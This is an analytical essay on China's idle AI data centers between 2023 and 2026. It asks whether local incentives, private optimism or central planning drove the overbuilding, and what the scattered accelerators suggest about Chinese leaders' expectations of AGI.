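Local officials rushed into solar panels and electric vehicles before computing, and American Affairs expects the same duplication in AI if nobody restrains them. In July 2025, Xi Jinping rebuked local officials for all choosing the same industries, naming AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. The title of Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that one surplus may even be contributing to another. If the same incentives produce too much of whatever the central government favors, idle AI centers show little more than that AI was one of the industries it favored.

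However, local incentives were already in place in early 2022, when western data centers had filled less than half of their racks, and those incentives had not produced a rush to buy accelerators. The rush came after ChatGPT. Sixth Tone dates its start to March 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, and Lotus placed its order that September. Both came before the October 2023 action plan, which set targets for AI compute. So private investors were excited about AI before the central government gave local officials numerical targets.

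The equipment these investors chose also suggests that they expected large demand for training, though they were wrong about who would get the business. Hong Rui, president of the computing company Turing New Intelligent Computing, told Wallstreetcn that in the early phase everyone hoarded chips, hoping to serve companies that pretrained large models. Many early centers had only a few dozen to a couple of hundred machines, far too few for pretraining, but their owners had bought the kind of hardware it needs. A builder who only wanted a subsidy could have chosen something cheaper.

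Speculation has also caused gluts outside China, without Chinese officials' involvement. Sixth Tone compares the data centers with Britain's railway boom in the 1840s and with the American fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, of which 85 to 95 percent lay unused by some estimates. So it is likely that optimism about AI started the rush to build, while local incentives made it larger, spread it across too many small sites and kept it going after the first doubts.

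The optimists were mostly investors and local officials. The central government set a target that would have continued the existing growth in total compute, and it encouraged vouchers, which shows that it considered AI computing worth promoting. But it had also promoted solar panels and electric cars without expecting either to transform the world within a few years. If incentives caused most of the overbuilding, the waste is little evidence of what national leaders expected from AI. If optimism caused most of it, the waste is better evidence of what Lotus and Jinji expected than of what the NDRC did.

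Central planners allowed the building to continue for about two years, from the first rush in spring 2023 until the NDRC tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after March 20, 2025. They may have been slow to notice how bad the problem was, or willing to tolerate some waste to have computing capacity ready.

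## Did the central government build spare capacity on purpose?

China's official policy is to build infrastructure such as railways, power lines and data centers moderately ahead of demand (适度超前), so some empty space in new data centers was acceptable from the start. It is much harder to find evidence that anyone in Beijing wanted expensive accelerators to sit idle.

### Advance building and its limits

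In April 2022 the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, the party body that steers the economy, applied the policy to computing. At a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping, it decided that China should plan ahead for infrastructure that drives industry and protects national security. Xinhua's *President Xi calls for advancing infrastructure development* (2022) lists supercomputing, cloud computing and AI platforms among the facilities to build, along with railways, ports and smart grids. The commission also wanted officials to consider a project's wider benefits over its whole life as well as its financial return. Local officials could have cited these decisions to defend a half-empty data center.

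According to a Chinese summary of the meeting, the commission also told officials to keep advance building within bounds (把握好超前建设的度) but did not define those bounds. The commission met seven months before ChatGPT appeared, so its members were probably thinking of computing in general rather than large language models.

Party leaders kept the policy of building ahead after the glut became public, but they also wanted better use of what China already had. The *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), adopted at a plenum that October, calls for new infrastructure built "with appropriate foresight," a mild translation of 适度超前. The same sentence calls for "intensive and efficient utilization" of the national computing network and other facilities. "Intensive" here means concentrating resources instead of scattering them.

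The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, contains a stronger warning. It says infrastructure should be moderately ahead of demand but "not excessively ahead" (不过度超前). This wording opens a chapter that also covers railways, power and water, so idle data centers cannot have been the only reason for it.

### Why chips are different from railways

Building a railway ahead of demand makes sense because construction takes years, half a line is of little use, and the finished track lasts for decades. Chinese officials and state media now describe computing in similar terms. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) compares computing power to water projects in the agricultural era and electricity in the industrial era. In July 2026, a Guiyang newspaper explained that the computing network had joined a group of six national networks, which gave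 it the same standing as water and power.

The comparison works for data center buildings but not for the chips inside them. Suppose that a facility opens with twice the capacity its customers need, and that demand grows by 20 percent a year, roughly the rate that Huanqiu expected for computing in 2022. Demand then takes almost four years to catch up:

ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 3.8 years

| Asset | Assumed life | Share of its life over before it is full |
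| --- | --- | --- |
| Railway line | 50 years | 8% |
| Data center building | 20 years | 19% |
| Accelerators | 3 years | All of it |

The lives of the railway and the building are round numbers for illustration. Three years is the assumption in Zakaria's cost model.

Buying the accelerators early was defensible for a planner who expected AI use to explode. If demand doubled every year, the accelerators would be full after one year and could justify their cost for two more. But buying them early was a bad idea for a planner who expected growth of about 24 percent a year, the rate implied by MIIT's 2023 target for total compute.

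### Protection against sanctions

Stockpiling the best chips before export controls tightened made sense only if the threat of tighter controls was large enough. At Epoch AI's rates, keeping a server idle costs about 24 percent of its price a year. If a new ban would double the value of the chips already in China, buying a year early pays off on average when the chance of a ban within that year is above 24 percent. The United States had already imposed one ban in 2022, so a buyer in 2023 could reasonably have thought the chance was higher.

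*China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, from the Berlin research institute MERICS, describes the national computing network as partly a response to American export controls, because it could help developers make better use of scarce chips. The controls cannot have been the original reason, since the NDRC launched the network in 2021, before they were imposed. Making better use of scarce chips is also nearly the opposite of keeping some in reserve.

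The Chinese government openly maintains deliberate reserves in other fields. The Five-Year Plan includes backups for key industries and the development of a "strategic hinterland." It also sets binding targets for grain and energy production capacity by 2030, including about 1.45 trillion jin (725 million tonnes) of grain. None of the plan's 20 main targets is for computing capacity. If leaders had wanted a national reserve of compute, they could have announced it in the same way, but they did not. They could have kept such a reserve secret, though it would be hard to hide in hundreds of commercial data centers.

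### A guaranteed market for Chinese chips

Public data centers can also be customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The Five-Year Plan calls for the government to buy more innovative domestic products, and for using new technology in order to improve it (以用促攻). The core site of the national supercomputing network, in Zhengzhou, runs tens of thousands of Chinese accelerators, according to the Guiyang newspaper.

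An industrial planner might therefore buy Chinese chips before anyone wants to rent them. Huawei earns the same revenue from an idle chip as from a busy one. But bugs in Huawei's software and programmers' unfamiliarity with it were among the main obstacles to using its hardware, and an idle chip does not help Huawei reduce either. So this motive is a much better explanation for why a public body would buy the chips than for why they would sit unused.

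### Strider and SCSP's case for a state campaign

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, goes furthest in treating the boom as deliberate. Strider sells intelligence to businesses and governments, and the Special Competitive Studies Project is a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. Their report describes a "state-directed campaign" to dominate AI and explicitly rejects the idea that the buildout is a market trend.

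Strider and SCSP identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. The 184 centers for which they found capacity figures totaled more than 750 EFLOPS, against the central government's target of 105 EFLOPS. They interpret the excess as building for higher future demand.

That interpretation is weak, because a sevenfold excess could equally mean that Beijing did not control the builders. The total also includes projects that existed only on paper, and many Chinese data center projects never got past planning.

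Strider and SCSP themselves report a sign that the central government had poor control over construction. In late 2023 central agencies ordered "rigid implementation" of the East Data West Computing layout and wanted 60 percent of new compute to be in the hubs. The two organizations infer from the order's tone that earlier construction may not have fully followed the layout. They also found that 88 of 856 organizations involved in the buildout, or about 10 percent, had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or entities under American sanctions. These ties suggest that the military can use some of the capacity, but not that it had the centers built.

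Central policy did encourage AI centers. But in their October 2023 plan, MIIT and its partner agencies also listed market demand as a basic principle and told the four western hubs to make better use of their existing facilities. Where less than half of the rack space was filled, new projects would need extra justification.

### Tighter rules from 2024 to 2026

The agencies strengthened that last rule in their July 2024 action plan for greener data centers. Cities should "in principle" plan no new large centers or clusters if they had data centers that had been running for at least a year and their overall rack-up rate was below 50 percent. The plan also set a nationwide rack-up target of 60 percent. The Strategist traces a 60 percent goal to a plan for 2021 to 2023, so central planners had been trying to fill racks since before the AI boom.

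The July 2024 plan was selective. The agencies told local governments to speed up energy reviews for AI centers in the national layout and to make sure these centers had enough power. Planners might write such rules if they wanted to expand a few favored sites while stopping waste elsewhere.

However, another line in the plan suggests that the agencies did not mean the hubs as a reserve. By the end of 2025, the hubs were supposed to use their computing resources at a rate "significantly" above the national average. The agencies would have expected a reserve to be less busy than other places.

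The NDRC's 2025 assessment went further if it led to the requirement for purchase agreements that Reuters' source described in the Malay Mail story. Applied strictly, that requirement would make it almost impossible to build data centers ahead of demand, because builders would need signed customers first. If the account is accurate, the NDRC wanted much less speculative capacity by 2025, whatever it had wanted before.

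State bodies kept spending, however. They had invested 12.4 billion yuan by late July 2025, a rate of about 22 billion a year, which is only about a tenth less than in 2024. Much of this money probably went to projects that predated the new rules, but most of it went to Xinjiang, which is outside the hubs.

Xi's rebuke to local officials in July 2025 is more ambiguous. The Strategist quotes him asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" He also warned against officials who make reckless investments and then leave before the debts come due. But he did not say that China as a whole had too much computing power, and a leader who wanted a few very large hubs and nothing in the other provinces could have asked the same question.

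The Five-Year Plan turns this preference into policy. Its section on computing calls for a coordinated layout and "orderly" construction, with faster building in the national hubs. Other regions may develop computing moderately if they have suitable conditions and local users who need fast responses. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that this wording reasserts central authority over where new capacity is built. She thinks American export controls are pushing China to get more out of the hardware it already has.

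Planned investment also looks restrained. The official plan for the communications sector, published in September 2026, puts investment in information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan for 2026 to 2030, less than 3 percent more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five years. The figure probably includes a lot of spending on phone and broadband networks and leaves out much of what internet companies spend on AI, so total investment in computing could still grow quickly. But the figure gives no sign that the ministry in charge is planning a new wave of building far ahead of demand.

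### The national computing network

The national computing network (全国一体化算力网) is the government's main project for putting scattered capacity to use. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told the Guiyang newspaper that using computing power should be as convenient as using electricity. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu 2026), published in the *People's Daily*, describes making computing resources in different regions work together as a pressing challenge.

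A government construction plan describes how one part of the system should work. A data center registers with a regional or industry node, which gives the center's computing resources a standard identifier, connects them through a common interface and monitors their operation. A customer can then search for suitable resources, buy time on them and send the job and its data. One national node links all the others.

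In its May 2025 interconnection plan, MIIT set a 2026 deadline for putting common standards in place and connecting the public computing resources of leading companies, and a 2028 deadline for standard connections to nearly all public computing power in the country. "Public" presumably means capacity offered to outside customers, which would exclude the machines that ByteDance or Alibaba keep for their own use.

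By the end of March 2026, a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million of China's 1.88 million PFLOPS of AI compute, or about 73 percent, according to figures from CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster. The connected share may include data centers that the platform can monitor but cannot send work to.

The difference can be enormous, as the provincial data bureau's figures for Jiangsu show. In 江苏省数据局's *江苏省数据基础设施发展报告（2025年）* (2026), the bureau reports that its platform covers all 284 of the province's data centers, with a total of about 88,290 PFLOPS. But it had linked only three centers for dispatch, with 1,100 PFLOPS available:

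1,100 / 88,290 ≈ 1.2 percent

Jiangsu is one province, and its figures are from the end of 2025. But it was the third place to connect to the national platform, so it is unlikely to be unusually far behind. If the same ratio applied nationwide, the platform could dispatch only about 17,000 of its 1.37 million PFLOPS.

Some operators report much better results. Huanqiu relays a claim that centers on the national supercomputing network raised their use of resources by an average of 40 percent in 2024. It does not say whether this means 40 percentage points or a relative increase, such as from 30 to 42 percent. Cao Zhiguang, an executive at the Henan branch of the computer maker Sugon, told the Guiyang newspaper that coordinating centers had raised use across the network from under 50 percent to full load. Sugon has an interest in the network's success, and growing demand for AI would have filled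 some of the machines anyway.

Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national research center for high-performance computers, is more cautious. He told the August 2025 conference covered by Huanqiu that incompatible chips and servers are a problem, but that commercial obstacles may be harder to overcome because the centers have different owners and business models. He is probably right, since an owner who earns a good price from local customers has little reason to let a distant platform schedule the machines. The centers most eager to join may therefore be those with the least attractive hardware.

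### Cheaper power for centers with Chinese chips

In November 2025 China began offering electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent to data centers that use Chinese-made chips, according to The Strategist. The magazine cites this as further evidence of weak demand, but also gives a simpler explanation: Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, and the government had restricted purchases of Nvidia chips. If officials had mainly been worried about weak demand for computing, they would have had no obvious reason to exclude centers that use Nvidia chips.

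Zakaria's model of a Huawei data center helps show what the subsidy can achieve. Electricity costs $0.35 billion of a three-year total of $6.94 billion, so a 50 percent discount would save about $0.175 billion:

- Share of the total cost, including construction and chips: 0.175 / 6.94 ≈ 2.5 percent
- Share of running costs once the center is built: 0.175 / 0.38 ≈ 46 percent

Few investors would build a new center for a saving of 2.5 percent. But an owner who has already paid for the chips could cut prices and still cover the remaining costs. The subsidy is therefore better suited to increasing the use of existing machines than to creating new capacity.

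The subsidies may not be a central policy. Caixin Global reported that several western and northern regions heavily subsidize electricity. In the July 2024 action plan, central agencies told local governments to remove their discounts for energy-intensive industries. If the new subsidies are local, the central government is tolerating a practice it discouraged sixteen months earlier, perhaps because the subsidies help Chinese chipmakers.

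### Carrying out a plan or fixing a mistake?

The computing network could be the last stage of a plan to build first and connect later, or an attempt to salvage data centers that nobody should have built. Its age favors a plan, because officials were working on it before the press reported on empty data centers. CAICT began working on a national computing platform in 2017, according to Huanqiu, and the October 2023 plan from MIIT and its partners included a system for scheduling computing jobs across regions.

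But the older documents describe the network as a way to match users with suitable machines, not as an outlet for a surplus that planners intended to create. The proposal for a state cloud service to sell surplus computing power became public only in 2025, when the NDRC was already trying to stop bad projects. Central officials seem to have used an existing project to deal with a surplus they had not planned.

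The construction rules also suggest that the surplus was unplanned. If it had been intentional, central agencies would have had little need to keep tightening the rules from 2023 to 2025 as it grew.

Unpublished documents could still change this conclusion. The most useful would be the approval files for the hub clusters from 2021 to 2023, especially their forecasts of each site's use in its first few years. Low use in 2024 would have been part of the plan if the NDRC had approved Qingyang or Zhongwei expecting 30 percent use that year, but a failure of the plan if it had expected 70 percent. Purchase records would show whether central ministries had paid for chips before there were customers. The results of the NDRC's 2025 assessment might show whether it considered any idle centers worth keeping in reserve.

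### Spare power, spare buildings and spare chips

The evidence that the government planned for spare capacity is strongest for electricity. The Five-Year Plan sets a binding target to increase energy production capacity by 13 percent between 2025 and 2030, and it includes huge wind and solar bases in the northern and western deserts. Data centers account for only 1.68 percent of China's electricity use, according to The Strategist, so planners cannot have chosen this target mainly for AI. But some of the surplus is unwanted, because western regions sometimes have to cut renewable output by more than 30 percent.

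Spare buildings were probably deliberate in some places. A national rack-up target of 60 percent means that planners could accept up to 40 percent of rack space being empty. China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, so about 5.5 million could have been empty. That is room for almost 14 gigawatts of servers at 2.5 kilowatts per rack, the figure implied by Qingyang's plans. The target was a minimum, and planners would presumably have preferred 80 percent, but the earlier overbuilding calculation suggests that accepting this much empty space can be sensible when buildings are cheap compared with chips. Deliberate spare capacity is a reasonable explanation for half-empty halls in Guizhou or Inner Mongolia, but a poor one for Shaanxi's 22 large data centers, which were outside the hubs.

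The case that the central government built spare chip capacity on purpose is weak. No publicly known central document sets a goal of keeping accelerators idle. Some buyers may have deliberately bought chips before they needed them, either to get Nvidia chips ahead of a ban or to support Huawei. Carriers like China Telecom, which says it builds moderately ahead of demand, may have done the same for their large clusters. But in March 2026 the Five-Year Plan still only called for studying the case for building ultra-large AI clusters (论证建设超大规模智算集群), where a central planner would most want spare chips. The idle accelerators that attracted the most attention were in small, scattered centers, which the central government had been trying to consolidate into fewer, larger ones since at least July 2024.

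## Did the waste reflect doubt that frontier training would soon pay?

A government that expected AGI within a few years would have had an obvious use for idle accelerators. In early 2025, the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate turned this into an argument about what people in China believed:

1. China gained more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000.
2. The chips went into many small clusters, and a lot of those were underused.
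3. Anyone who was convinced that AGI was near would have pulled the chips together.
4. Nobody did, so nobody with enough money or power was convinced.

ChinaTalk favors the Skeptic's case, especially on government policy. That is probably right, mainly because of what officials said and funded, while the scattering of chips is weaker evidence.

### Could anyone have gathered the chips?

Most of the Nvidia chips that China legally imported that year were reduced-performance versions, mainly the H20. A million H20s equal fewer than 170,000 H100s in computing power, and Huawei's 200,000 Ascend 910Bs add the equivalent of roughly 76,000 more. Leaving smuggled chips aside, a government that seized the whole year's supply could have matched two American clusters of 100,000 H100s each, with a little left over.

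But training a frontier model at the time didn't require 100,000 H100s. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000, which is equivalent to roughly 100,000 H20s, and that many H20s made up a tenth of the year's legal imports. So China had enough chips for at least one national project on the scale of Llama 3.

Moving chips out of a hundred county data centers would have been slow, and linking them where they stood was technically very hard. A government could have avoided both problems by putting its next orders in one place. A high-end server with eight accelerators cost about 2.5 million yuan, so the servers for the 10,000-accelerator cluster that CAICT recommends for pretraining would have cost:

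1,250 × 2.5 million yuan ≈ 3.1 billion yuan

By Reuters' count, state bodies spent 24.7 billion yuan on computing centers in 2024. The servers for one cluster would have cost about an eighth of that. Even if the building and network had doubled the cost, the public sector could have afforded several clusters.

This makes the Skeptic's argument harder to dismiss, because it no longer depends on moving anyone's chips. But the 24.7 billion yuan belonged to many local governments and state companies, and a city that paid for a data center generally wanted it nearby. Beijing would have had to overrule them in 2023 or 2024, and it only began screening their projects in 2025. The scattered purchases show that no national leader considered frontier training urgent enough to take over local spending, but a leader could have thought AGI fairly likely and still left it alone.

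The American government did not gather its country's chips into large clusters either. Companies such as Meta and xAI built those clusters with private money, so they are poor evidence of what officials in Washington believed. Chinese developers had much less money, so an effort on the same scale would have needed more help from the state. By early 2025, Microsoft had invested about $14 billion in OpenAI, while Alibaba had invested $1 billion in Moonshot AI, one of the best-funded Chinese startups.

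A government that believed in AGI might also have started with chip factories. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that China's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency is a "Manhattan Project-like program." So Beijing can concentrate money and authority on something it considers urgent. New chip factories take years to pay off, so they are a sensible priority for a government that expects AGI in the late 2030s but too slow for one that expects it in two years.

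### The projects with 1,024 GPUs

The Skeptic's best evidence about the central government is a funding round at MIIT. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, endorsed developing AGI in spring 2023. The ministry then made AGI one of the areas that applicants could work on, along with others such as humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. According to ChinaTalk, applicants for the AGI projects had until 2025 to build data centers of only 1,024 GPUs.

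A center of that size has a tenth of the accelerators that CAICT recommends for pretraining and about 6 percent of the number Meta used for Llama 3. If the projects used Ascend 910Bs, each center would have had about 385 PFLOPS, but CAICT says that pretraining a general-purpose model takes computing power on the scale of EFLOPS, or thousands of PFLOPS. The officials who wrote this call probably did not expect the winners to build AGI.

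However, the funding round was a call for research projects, not a national construction plan, and 1,024 may have been the minimum that applicants had to demonstrate. China Mobile was building clusters ten times as large around the same time, with its own money. The round is good evidence of how one ministry used the term AGI in 2023, but weaker evidence of how much the state was prepared to build.

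Other state funding was also spread thinly. ChinaTalk reports that an earlier national AI "megaproject" spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years for the AI industry. The bank's chairman named computing centers in the eight hubs as a priority, which would help concentrate capacity. But the money is also meant for robotics, drones, new materials and biomanufacturing, and a state bank is unlikely to back a risky bet on AGI.

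### One Chinese term with two meanings

Much of the disagreement about Beijing's aims is about how to translate 通用人工智能, which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of tasks. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders first used the phrase in the Politburo's 2023 statement. A few months later, an article in the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, explained the statement by contrasting general-purpose AI with AI built for a single task, and said the general kind was still at an early stage.

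The Believer replies that everyone was talking about human-level AI that spring, so the Politburo must have discussed it too. That is plausible, but other parts of the government did not act as if AGI were urgent. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed rules that would have required AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call this standard effectively impossible to meet. The regulator softened the rules in July after companies and scholars objected, but Baidu still waited months for permission to release its chatbot to the public.

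The meaning is clearer when a document describes the intended system. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new research institute, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is close to the usual English meaning of AGI. So at least some state money went to AGI in the strong sense two years before ChatGPT.

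### What outside analysts think Beijing wants

Several analysts conclude that Beijing mainly wants AI used throughout the economy. The best-known version of this view is a June 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. Chan (2025), who led the report, summarizes it in *China's AI industrial policy*. The summary says policymakers want a resilient AI industry that raises productivity in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not focused on winning a race to AGI, though DeepSeek and some other companies are. In April 2026 Chan went further, telling Congress that achieving AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

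*Full Stack* itself (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains the scattered chips differently. It lists the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies as an example of wasteful industrial policy, and attributes limits on the compute available to developers to American export controls. It agrees with the Skeptic about Beijing's aims but does not treat the waste as a sign of disbelief.

Export controls also make it harder to infer the Chinese government's beliefs from its policies. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan writes that China emphasizes efficient models, wide adoption and robots partly because its companies cannot compete with American ones on compute. A government with few good chips would probably encourage efficiency whatever it thought about AGI.

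In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent. The advisers see current methods as a promising step toward it, but probably not enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also find it unclear whether the top leaders would want AGI. This is some of the most relevant testimony available, because advisers shape what leaders hear. But the essay names none of the advisers, and the two researchers want more cooperation between China and the United States, which is easier to argue for if China is not racing to build AGI.

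*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a Jamestown Foundation essay from autumn 2025, makes the opposite case. It traces AGI from a research topic in the 2017 national AI plan to BIGAI in 2020, a set of Beijing city measures in 2023, and a 2025 Shanghai program that divides AGI into subfields. Its main point is that spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI support each other, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. This is a fair objection to Chan and anyone else who treats the two as alternatives.

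The evidence is less convincing for the central government than for the cities. The essay treats the State Council's August 2025 plan for "AI Plus," the campaign to put AI into every industry, as a decision to make AGI a national goal. Yet the passages it quotes are about intelligent agents, scientific models and companies built around AI. It also uses phrases such as "AGI-adjacent" and "tacit endorsement," which suggests that this reading relies heavily on inference.

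Some of the local examples may have more to do with filling data centers than with expectations of human-level AI. In December 2023, Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" contest that drew more than 120 companies, and days later Wuhu in Anhui held another. Ulanqab is a data center city in a hub province, and Wuhu is one of the ten national clusters. Anhui offered subsidies to winners who set up in the province. Officials who needed to fill data centers had good reason to hold such a contest even if they had never thought about human-level AI.

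In *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) also hold that AGI is a national goal. They think China is pursuing it partly by a different route, in which AI learns by interacting with the physical world and with people. Their main example is Wuhan, where one state-backed institute is building a "social simulator" and another has worked with Huawei to develop a large model called Zidong Taichu.

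The Wuhan AI Computing Center, one of China's intelligent computing centers, runs Zidong Taichu, which its developers call a path to AGI. The center had 400 PFLOPS in September 2024, equivalent to about 1,060 Ascend 910Bs and close to the size of MIIT's 1,024-GPU projects. It also served some 300 companies. If Hannas and colleagues are right about the route to AGI, leaders who believed in AGI might have seen no need for 100,000 chips in one place. The scattered chips would then indicate doubt about scaling up large language models rather than about AGI.

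American Affairs takes a position between the two camps, arguing that the central government has not settled on one approach and supports several at once. It says the view with the most influence on policy is that AI resembles electricity, and that most of the benefit goes to those who find uses for it. Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who popularized this view, wrote in 2018 that AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. American Affairs warns against assuming that officials agree with him, and says there are new reasons to think they take superintelligence seriously. Its account best fits 2023, when the Politburo praised AGI, MIIT funded it alongside the metaverse, and the internet regulator nearly made chatbots illegal.

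### DeepSeek and the disappearing tenants

Doubts among developers and investors are easier to show. By early 2025, only about 14 Chinese companies were still investing in large-scale training. Kai-Fu Lee's startup, 01.AI, was among those that had retreated. Hangzhou-based DeepSeek gave other companies a strong reason to stop when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone could download and adapt R1 for free, so a small company that pretrained its own model would spend a lot of money and probably end up with something worse.

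DeepSeek also showed that training could take much less compute. An assessment of Chinese AI computing from IDC says that DeepSeek's methods reduced training compute to a tenth of what Llama 3 needed. If that refers to Meta's run of 54 days on 16,000 H100s, the new requirement would be:

16,000 × 54 / 10 = 86,400 H100-days

A cluster of 1,024 H100s could do that in 12 weeks. The same number of Ascend 910Bs would take about seven months if they ran equally efficiently. So MIIT's target looked a little less absurd after R1, though the ministry could not have known this when it chose the number.

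DeepSeek cannot have caused the original glut, because Chinese reporters had found idle servers in late 2023 and 36Kr published its article about unrented GPUs a month before R1 came out. At most, DeepSeek took away the customers that struggling data center operators still hoped to attract.

DeepSeek's model reduced demand for training chips, but it also made AGI seem more likely. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, an investor who had called AGI's advocates delusional in 2024, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI. Empty training centers in the spring of 2025 are therefore a poor measure of how many people in China thought AGI was coming.

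The remaining developers had no large clusters to rent, though at least one could have paid for one. At 75,000 yuan a month for each server, 10,000 H100s would have cost about 1.1 billion yuan ($160 million) a year, and Alibaba's $1 billion investment in Moonshot could have covered that for six years. But a landlord charging this rent would have needed 34 months just to recover the price of the servers, and only about 14 companies in the country might have wanted such a cluster. Declining to build one therefore made business sense, even for someone who expected AGI.

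The evidence above concerns tenants and private investors. As for the state, Singer and Sheehan observe that China's leaders seemed surprised by DeepSeek's success. If so, those leaders had not expected a Chinese company to reach the frontier by early 2025. They could have thought frontier training would pay off for OpenAI and still doubted that a Chinese public cluster would produce anything comparable.

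### Did China start building large clusters?

By the end of 2025, China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators each, according to a National Data Administration report relayed by Huanqiu. The Skeptic's claim that nobody was concentrating chips was therefore out of date within a year, at least for clusters of this size.

The 42 clusters contain at least 420,000 accelerators. If these were all Ascend 910Bs, they would have about 158 EFLOPS, or 10 percent of the country's 1,590 EFLOPS of AI compute. If they were all H100s, the share would be 26 percent. Some clusters surely have far more than 10,000 accelerators, so the true share could be well above these figures. But much of China's AI compute was probably in smaller groups.

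The total is also weak evidence of the state's beliefs, because it does not separate clusters owned by state carriers from those owned by Alibaba and other private companies. A 10,000-chip cluster was also no longer at the frontier, since OpenAI had used 25,000 chips for GPT-4 about three years earlier.

Electricity figures show that computing is moving into the hubs. According to a National Energy Administration report, also relayed by Huanqiu, data centers in the eight hubs increased their power use by an average of about 39.5 percent a year over the past three years, which works out to a 2.7-fold increase. In the Inner Mongolia hub, the average was 66.5 percent, or a 4.6-fold increase. But a hub can contain dozens of separate data centers, so a growing hub does not necessarily have the large clusters that frontier training needs.

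In Guizhou, for example, compute is spread across about 50 data centers, including some under construction. The province expects to have 190 EFLOPS in 2026, which American Affairs equates with 47,000 H100s, about a quarter of the compute at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. This assumes about 4 PFLOPS per H100, the chip's highest rating for 8-bit arithmetic. If Guizhou reports its compute at FP16, as the National Data Administration does for the country, 190 EFLOPS would equal about 190,000 H100s, roughly as many as Colossus has. Even on that higher estimate, the average center would have the compute of only 3,800 H100s.

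The largest Chinese sites came later. Epoch AI put the campuses in Ulanqab and Hohhot at 123,000 and 81,000 H100-equivalents in late 2026. Both are big enough for serious training, but they belong to companies.

### The Five-Year Plan and Xi's speeches

The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's forum. It mentions AGI (通用人工智能) in one cautious phrase, which encourages exploring development paths toward it. Beijing's city government had used almost the same words in its 2023 measures. The plan calls only for studying whether to build ultra-large clusters, but says the country should "fully implement" AI Plus.

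Johanna Costigan, an editor of the forum, notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention AGI. She infers that leaders see it as a longer-term goal, worth including in a five-year plan but not pressing enough for a one-year plan. An annual report mostly lists things to be done that year, which alone could explain why a research goal is missing. Still, a government that expected AGI by 2027 would be very unlikely to leave it out.

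Xi Jinping's statements have become more dramatic, but they are still mostly about the economy. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China should achieve superiority in AI and improve its chips and software, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The session was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) notes that state television emphasized an "application-oriented approach" in its headline for the session.

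In January 2026 Xi called AI an "epoch-making" transformation and compared it to the industrial revolution, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). But he also placed it alongside quantum computing and biotechnology. Luke James writes in Tom's Hardware that Xi wanted officials to fit new technologies to local conditions and existing industries. That approach is close to the opposite of a national push toward one goal.

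Xi (2026) went further in *Full text*, his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. He asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and said AI must always remain under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told DigiChina that this was his first known AI-specific warning about loss of control. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate had argued that nobody worries about existential risk without believing in transformative AI. The speech may not show that belief, because an official could also worry about losing control of software agents or robots far less capable than AGI. Arcesati thinks it is still unclear whether Chinese leaders share the concerns about superintelligence that are common in the West.

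Chinese officials have said very little about superintelligence. When President Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" in September 2026, China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to this, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The reply was a diplomatic courtesy and is almost no evidence of what the ministry expects.

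None of these statements shows what leaders thought in 2023 and 2024, when local governments were ordering the accelerators that later sat idle. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese decision makers had treated the safety of the most capable models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested in it as the gap closed. If their expectations about AI changed in the same way, they were probably lower during the building boom than now.

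### Which doubt did officials have?

There is little sign that Chinese leaders thought AGI was impossible. The state has funded AGI research since at least 2020, through BIGAI and the Wuhan institutes, and included exploring paths toward AGI in a national plan. Governments do not usually fund research on something they have ruled out, though the amounts were small and some of the evidence is uncertain because the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous.

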